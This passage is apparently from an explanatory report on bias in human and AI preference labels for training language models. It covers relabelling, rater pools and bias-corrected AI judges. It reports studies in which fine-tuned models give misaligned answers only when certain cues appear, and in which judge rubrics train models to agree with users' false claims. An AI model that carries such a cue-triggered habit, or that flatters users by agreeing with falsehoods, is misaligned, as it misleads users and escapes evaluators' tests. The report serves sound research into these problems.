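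Correct data that closely resembles the bad data can hide the resulting misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of misaligned recipes and very similar harmless ones. The models gave no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts, whatever the share of misaligned recipes. When prompts contained cues related to the misaligned recipes, the models did give misaligned answers, and more often as the share of those recipes increased.

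Preference training could produce a similar pattern. If raters reward mistakes mainly when a confident user makes a claim that is hard to check, correct labels elsewhere might confine the habit to those conversations. The model would then do well on general tests but still give in to these users. This is speculative, because the recipes were deliberately bad and the models learned by imitation, but the possibility means that a good average score can't rule out a narrow habit.

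### Mistakes that people really made

The closest published test of natural human error is in an appendix, where Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed material written by people. One dataset contained 6,000 insecure functions from real software, and another contained 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions. A third contained 1,876 questions and answers that were unsuitable for other reasons, such as referring to a graph the model couldn't see. For comparison, they also trained models on good human code and answers.

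Some of these models gave misaligned answers after only five to ten training steps, but they became incoherent at the same time. Models trained on the flawed datasets were only slightly and inconsistently worse than those trained on good ones. Among models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, whichever dataset was used. The toxic persona feature also stayed mostly inactive. Having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the human text reduced both misalignment and incoherence, so the text's unfamiliar style may have done more harm than its mistakes.

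A version of GPT-4o without safety training behaved differently. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before the experiment, and up to three times as often after training on human data. Even good human data raised the rate, and most of the bad answers were of the same few kinds as before, so fine-tuning itself seems to have amplified faults the model already had.

These results are evidence against the idea that honest human mistakes make a well-behaved model malicious, but Wang and colleagues don't rule it out. Their datasets also contain single answers to imitate rather than choices between two answers, and the 44 questions test for malice, not flattery or overconfidence. A habit of pleasing people could have spread widely without affecting the score.

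Researchers could test directly whether such a habit spreads by training two copies of a model on the same preference pairs, one with the raters' original labels and the other with labels corrected wherever outside evidence showed that a rater was wrong. If the experiment were repeated enough times to rule out chance, any consistent difference between the copies on unrelated tests would be an effect of the mistakes.

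Persona vectors could make small differences easier to detect. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers start with a description of a trait and compare the model's average internal activity in two groups of examples, one with the trait and one without:

$$v = \bar a_{\text{with trait}} - \bar a_{\text{without trait}}$$

Moving the model's activity along $v$ strengthens the trait, and moving it the other way suppresses it. Researchers can also use $v$ to monitor a trait without changing the model. They could compare the two copies along vectors for flattery, invented facts and malice. They would still have to check any shift against the models' answers, because the toxic persona feature became more active in some of Wang and colleagues' models that gave no malicious answers.

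## Can better raters, cleaner labels or AI judges remove the bias?

Some remedies change the reward rather than the labels, for example by penalizing agreement or adding a bonus for well-calibrated confidence. A developer can also try to fix the labels by correcting the wrong ones, collecting better ones from people, or having an AI model write them. These three ways of fixing labels can all reduce random error. Systematic error is harder to remove, because the developer needs some way of knowing which answer the raters should have preferred.

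### Finding out what raters reward

Studies of rater bias usually start with a suspicion, for example that raters like long answers, and test for it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, built a method that can also find preferences nobody suspected. It has three steps:

1. An embedding model converts each answer in a pair into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. The researchers subtract one list from the other and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It learns to reconstruct each difference from a few of 32 features, about four per pair. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.
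2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the answers apart, such as the use of emojis. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its values well enough.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the raters' choices, allowing for length:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

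Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta_j$ shows how strongly raters reward the feature. The researchers try five descriptions of each feature, which takes 48,000 AI judgements per dataset. At Lambert's figure of under a cent per AI label, that would cost less than $480.

The first two steps don't use the labels, so a developer can run them before paying any raters. If no pair in a dataset contrasts a correction with an agreeing answer, even perfect raters can't express a preference between the two. How developers generate the answers affects which contrasts the pairs contain. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to give answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content.

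Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets and describe five in detail. The table shows some of the preferences they found, each measured as the change in an answer's chance of winning.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
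| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Stays optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

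Some of these preferences conflict. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers marked down answers that helped with harmful requests, while Chatbot Arena's voters marked down refusals, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory labels. The results also complicate the earlier finding that Community Alignment's raters hardly favour agreement, because those raters favoured optimism without criticism, whereas Reddit users preferred answers with a critical stance.

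A feature can also predict raters' choices without being the reason for them. Community Alignment's raters seem to have rejected the answers about sustainability because they were off topic. For example, one answer to a request for formal outfits recommended renting or thrift shopping to protect the environment. A reward model could still learn to penalise answers that mention sustainability, even where it is relevant.

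The method is poorly suited to detecting whether raters favor answers that agree with a user's false claims. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. The autoencoder is also given only the answers, although whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the user said. The method would therefore be more likely to reveal that raters dislike hedging than that they accept Sydney as Australia's capital. Its features captured 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on average across datasets, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

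In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) use a language model to propose principles that would explain the labels on pairs of answers, such as selecting the more polite answer. They keep the principles that best help a model reproduce the labels. When they reversed all the labels in one dataset, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without the principles and 66% with principles derived from 65 pairs, so the method can detect a strong, unusual preference in a small sample. But when Movva and colleagues ran it on Chatbot Arena, none of the principles captured the voters' preference for unsafe answers.

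### Relabelling

Once developers have found an unwanted preference, they can reverse the labels that reflect it. In the Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer typically declined a harmful or sexual request and the other complied. Voters nearly always chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these labels and trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the modified data.

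After relabelling, the reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 37%, but it should be 37 percentage points. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. This is good evidence that a small number of labels can have a large effect on a reward model. However, the researchers did not train a policy, and the relabelled reward model still got more than half of the safety items wrong.

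The voters probably did prefer the answers they chose, so these labels are also not mistakes in the usual sense. The developer has overruled the voters for safety. That is easy to defend when the request is dangerous, but the same technique could replace any preference the developer dislikes.

Relabelling could in principle reduce sycophancy too. Suppose raters chose the agreeing answer in 60 of 100 pairs where the user was mistaken. Reversing 20 of those 60 labels would make the correction the preferred answer in 60 pairs, and the fitted reward difference would change from 0.41 in favour of agreement to 0.41 against it. But the developer must first find pairs in which the user was wrong. If the developer uses a detector that mistakes true claims for false ones, correct labels would be reversed, which could teach the model to contradict users who are right.

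### Better raters and working conditions

Other remedies change who labels the answers or how the labelers work. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from comparing labels, with few tests on trained models.

| Change | Error it could reduce | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Expert raters | Missed factual mistakes | Labels |
| More time and fact-checking tools | Missed factual mistakes | Labels, without a direct comparison |
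| Repeated items | Random error | Labels |
| Several raters per pair | Random error | Reward models and a small summarizer, for filtering by agreement |
| A different pool of raters | Biases of particular groups | Labels |
| A judge who did not write the prompt | Misconceptions the user holds | Labels, without a direct comparison |

If several raters judge each pair, they can outvote a careless one, but majority voting makes a shared bias worse. The next table shows how often the majority is wrong if raters judge independently. In one case each rater errs at random 16% of the time, and in the other each has a 60% chance of choosing a wrong but pleasing answer.

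| Raters per pair | Majority wrong, random error | Majority wrong, shared preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 60% |
| 3 | 7% | 65% |
| 5 | 3% | 68% |

Training on every vote instead of the majority's choice would avoid this increase but leave the original 60% in place. Extra raters are an expensive way to reduce even random error. By the earlier formula for how many labels a developer needs, reducing the flip rate from 16% to 7% makes each label about 1.6 times as useful but triples its price. It would usually be better to spend the money on single labels for new pairs, unless the developer wants to know where people disagree.

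Giving raters more time per pair involves a similar trade-off. If they took three times as long and their random error fell from 16% to 5%, each label would be worth 1.75 times as much, again for three times the wages. The extra time makes more sense if it reduces systematic error. If careful checking lowered the share of raters who chose the pleasing but wrong answer from 60% to 40%, most labels would favour the correct answer. Collecting more hasty labels could not achieve this.

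Raters probably need more than time and permission to check answers. Hosking and colleagues' raters could look facts up and Wen and colleagues' programmers could run tests, but both groups still missed many errors. An interface that checked answers automatically, for instance by opening every link, might help more because raters would see the results without asking for them. It would have caught the broken links that Anthropic's crowdworkers overlooked.

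Experts should be better at spotting mistakes in their own field, but they cost more, and MultiPref's experts gave different verdicts on half of their pairs. Expertise also does little to stop raters from favoring confident or agreeable prose. A developer could save money by sending experts only the pairs that depend on a technical claim.

A small number of repeated items can be used to estimate a rater's random error. A rater who errs 16% of the time, independently each time, will contradict their earlier choice on 27% of repeated pairs. With 50 repeats per 1,000 labels, that is about 13 contradictions, compared with about 5 for a rater who errs 5% of the time and 21 for one who errs 30% of the time. But repeats won't reveal the bias of a rater who always prefers flattery, because that rater's choices will be consistent. Removing inconsistent raters can also change which content the majority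 considers harmful.

The choice of raters affects which responses the labels favor. Movva and colleagues found that raters in Community Alignment strongly preferred lists to paragraphs on average, but estimated that 18% of individual raters preferred paragraphs. The preference for lists varied with age, gender and education, while the preference for traditional, cautious choices varied by country. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that more representative groups of raters might better capture people's objections to inappropriate validation, but they did not train a model to test this.

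They also report results that bear on whether users should judge answers to their own prompts, as they do in Chatbot Arena. There, the margin in favour of more agreeable answers was 7.8 points when the stakes were low and 16.3 when they were high. Among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, it fell from 12.5 points at low stakes to 2.9 at high stakes. People may want agreement most when the problem is their own. But Community Alignment's raters also started their own conversations, and the margin there stayed below 2 points at both levels. Writing the prompt therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce the bias, though having a personal stake in the answer might be. A judge other than the user also has to guess what the user wanted.

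Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain makes raters favour comforting answers. If so, shorter shifts or less distressing material might help. Spreading the same material over more raters would help only if the bias sets in after heavy exposure. If the bias grows in proportion to exposure, each rater would become slightly biased instead of a few becoming very biased, and the average bias in the labels would not change.

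### Do AI judges escape the problem?

AI judges don't get tired, and they can apply the same instructions to every pair. But they make consistent mistakes. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI judges favour long answers, answers shown in a certain position, their own writing and sycophantic answers.

An AI judge's instructions can add bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with values that sound harmless, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. From 3,602 values, they deliberately chose 20 that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each value from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric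 that rewarded its opposite.

The researchers used these rubrics to train Llama 3.2 3B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. It divides each answer's distance from the average by the spread of the scores:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_r}$$

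Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\mu$ is the group's average and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Because the formula divides by $\sigma_r$, a slight bias can have a large effect when the answers are otherwise equal. If two agreeing answers score 7.2 and two corrections score 7.0, the normalised values are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 8 and 2.

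After 1,000 training steps, the researchers measured how often each model agreed with users when it should not have.

| Judge's rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Stresses the value (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Suppresses the value (average of 20) | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, stressing the value produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, by 2.95 points on average. The largest difference was 5.98 points, for supportiveness. The average difference grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, and it might have grown further with longer training.

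This is good evidence that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but little evidence of how often that happens. The researchers chose the values to produce the effect, and with 20 randomly chosen values the differences went in both directions. They also tested only one small model and one training method. The suppressing rubrics lowered inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with the neutral judge, so rewriting the rubric, which takes almost no work, left most of the sycophancy in place in this experiment.

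### Correcting AI labels with human ones

AI labels are cheap but biased, so a developer might use a small set of trusted human labels to measure the bias and subtract it, a technique called prediction-powered inference. Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and prefers the answer that agrees with the user in 60% of them. On a separate sample of 200 pairs, the judge prefers the agreeing answer in 62%, but people prefer it in 45%. The judge overstates the preference for agreement by 17 points, so the corrected figure for the large set is 43%. Such estimates are unbiased (correct on average) as long as the human labels are right.

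Such a correction also carries over the chance errors of the small human sample. Frankel and colleagues cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, unbiased corrections can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

ABC-Align accepts some bias in return for less chance error. In terms of the example, its estimate is

$$\text{AI}_{200} + a\,(\text{human}_{200} - \text{AI}_{200}) + b\,(\text{AI}_{10{,}000} - \text{AI}_{200})$$

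With $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1, this is the full correction and gives 43%. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, it ignores the human labels and gives 60%. In training, the method applies the same formula to the gradient, the direction in which a batch of labels would change the model's weights, and adjusts $a$ and $b$ as it goes. If AI labels are plentiful, the best value of $a$ is

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + s^2}$$

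where $B$ is the judge's bias and $s$ is the sampling error that remains because there are so few human labels. If $s$ is 3 points, a bias of 17 points gives an $a$ of 0.97, which removes nearly all of it. A bias of 2 points gives 0.31, which leaves about 1.4 points in place.

Leaving a small bias alone makes the labels more accurate overall, but the bias could be a problem under strong optimization. A remaining bias of 1.4 points turns an even split into 51.4 to 48.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would then give the agreeing answer at odds of about 1.75 to one.

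Frankel and colleagues tested the method on a reward model, keeping the original preference labels for 5% of the pairs and using AI labels for the rest. The AI labels came from four other models of varying quality. The table shows how accurately the trained reward model predicted held-out preferences.

| AI judge's agreement with the original labels | Original labels only | Both kinds, uncorrected | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
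|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with every judge, including the one in the bottom row, whose scoring layer was untrained. That judge's labels were no better than guesses, yet using them with ABC-Align raised accuracy by five points. Useful information in the labels can't easily explain that gain, so part of the improvement with the better judges may also come from something else, such as more stable training.

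The method also did best in tests of policy training. With DPO and 5% of the original labels, the policy ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, against 67% when the researchers pooled both kinds of label without correction. But these tests are weak evidence about human labels. The DPO test used UltraFeedback, whose original labels came from AI feedback, and the researchers simulated the judge's mistakes by flipping 10% of the labels at random. The GRPO test used mathematics problems with verifiable answers. None of the tests measured flattery or overconfidence.

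### When the human labels share the bias

The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so it can remove only the part of the judge's bias that people don't share. Suppose a careful check of the facts would favour the agreeing answer in 20% of the 200 pairs. People chose it in 45%, so even the full correction lowers the rate only to 43%, still 23 points too high. If people had chosen it in 62%, as often as the AI judge did, the measured bias would be zero. ABC-Align would then rely almost entirely on the AI labels, and the judge would seem accurate when tested on more labels from the same people.

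The small set therefore needs better labels than ordinary preference data, and a developer can afford them because the set is small. Labelling 10,000 pairs with an AI judge costs less than $100 at Lambert's rate. An expert paid $100 per pair, with time to check every claim, would cost $20,000 for 200 pairs and $200,000 for 2,000.

For factual claims, the trusted labels don't have to be preferences. In the mathematics test, Frankel and colleagues checked whether answers were correct instead of relying on human judgement. A developer could do the same with prompts that contain known misconceptions, labelling the response that corrects the misconception as better whatever raters think of its tone. But there is no answer key when a user asks whether they treated a friend fairly, so the bias correction can be no better than the people who supply the trusted labels.
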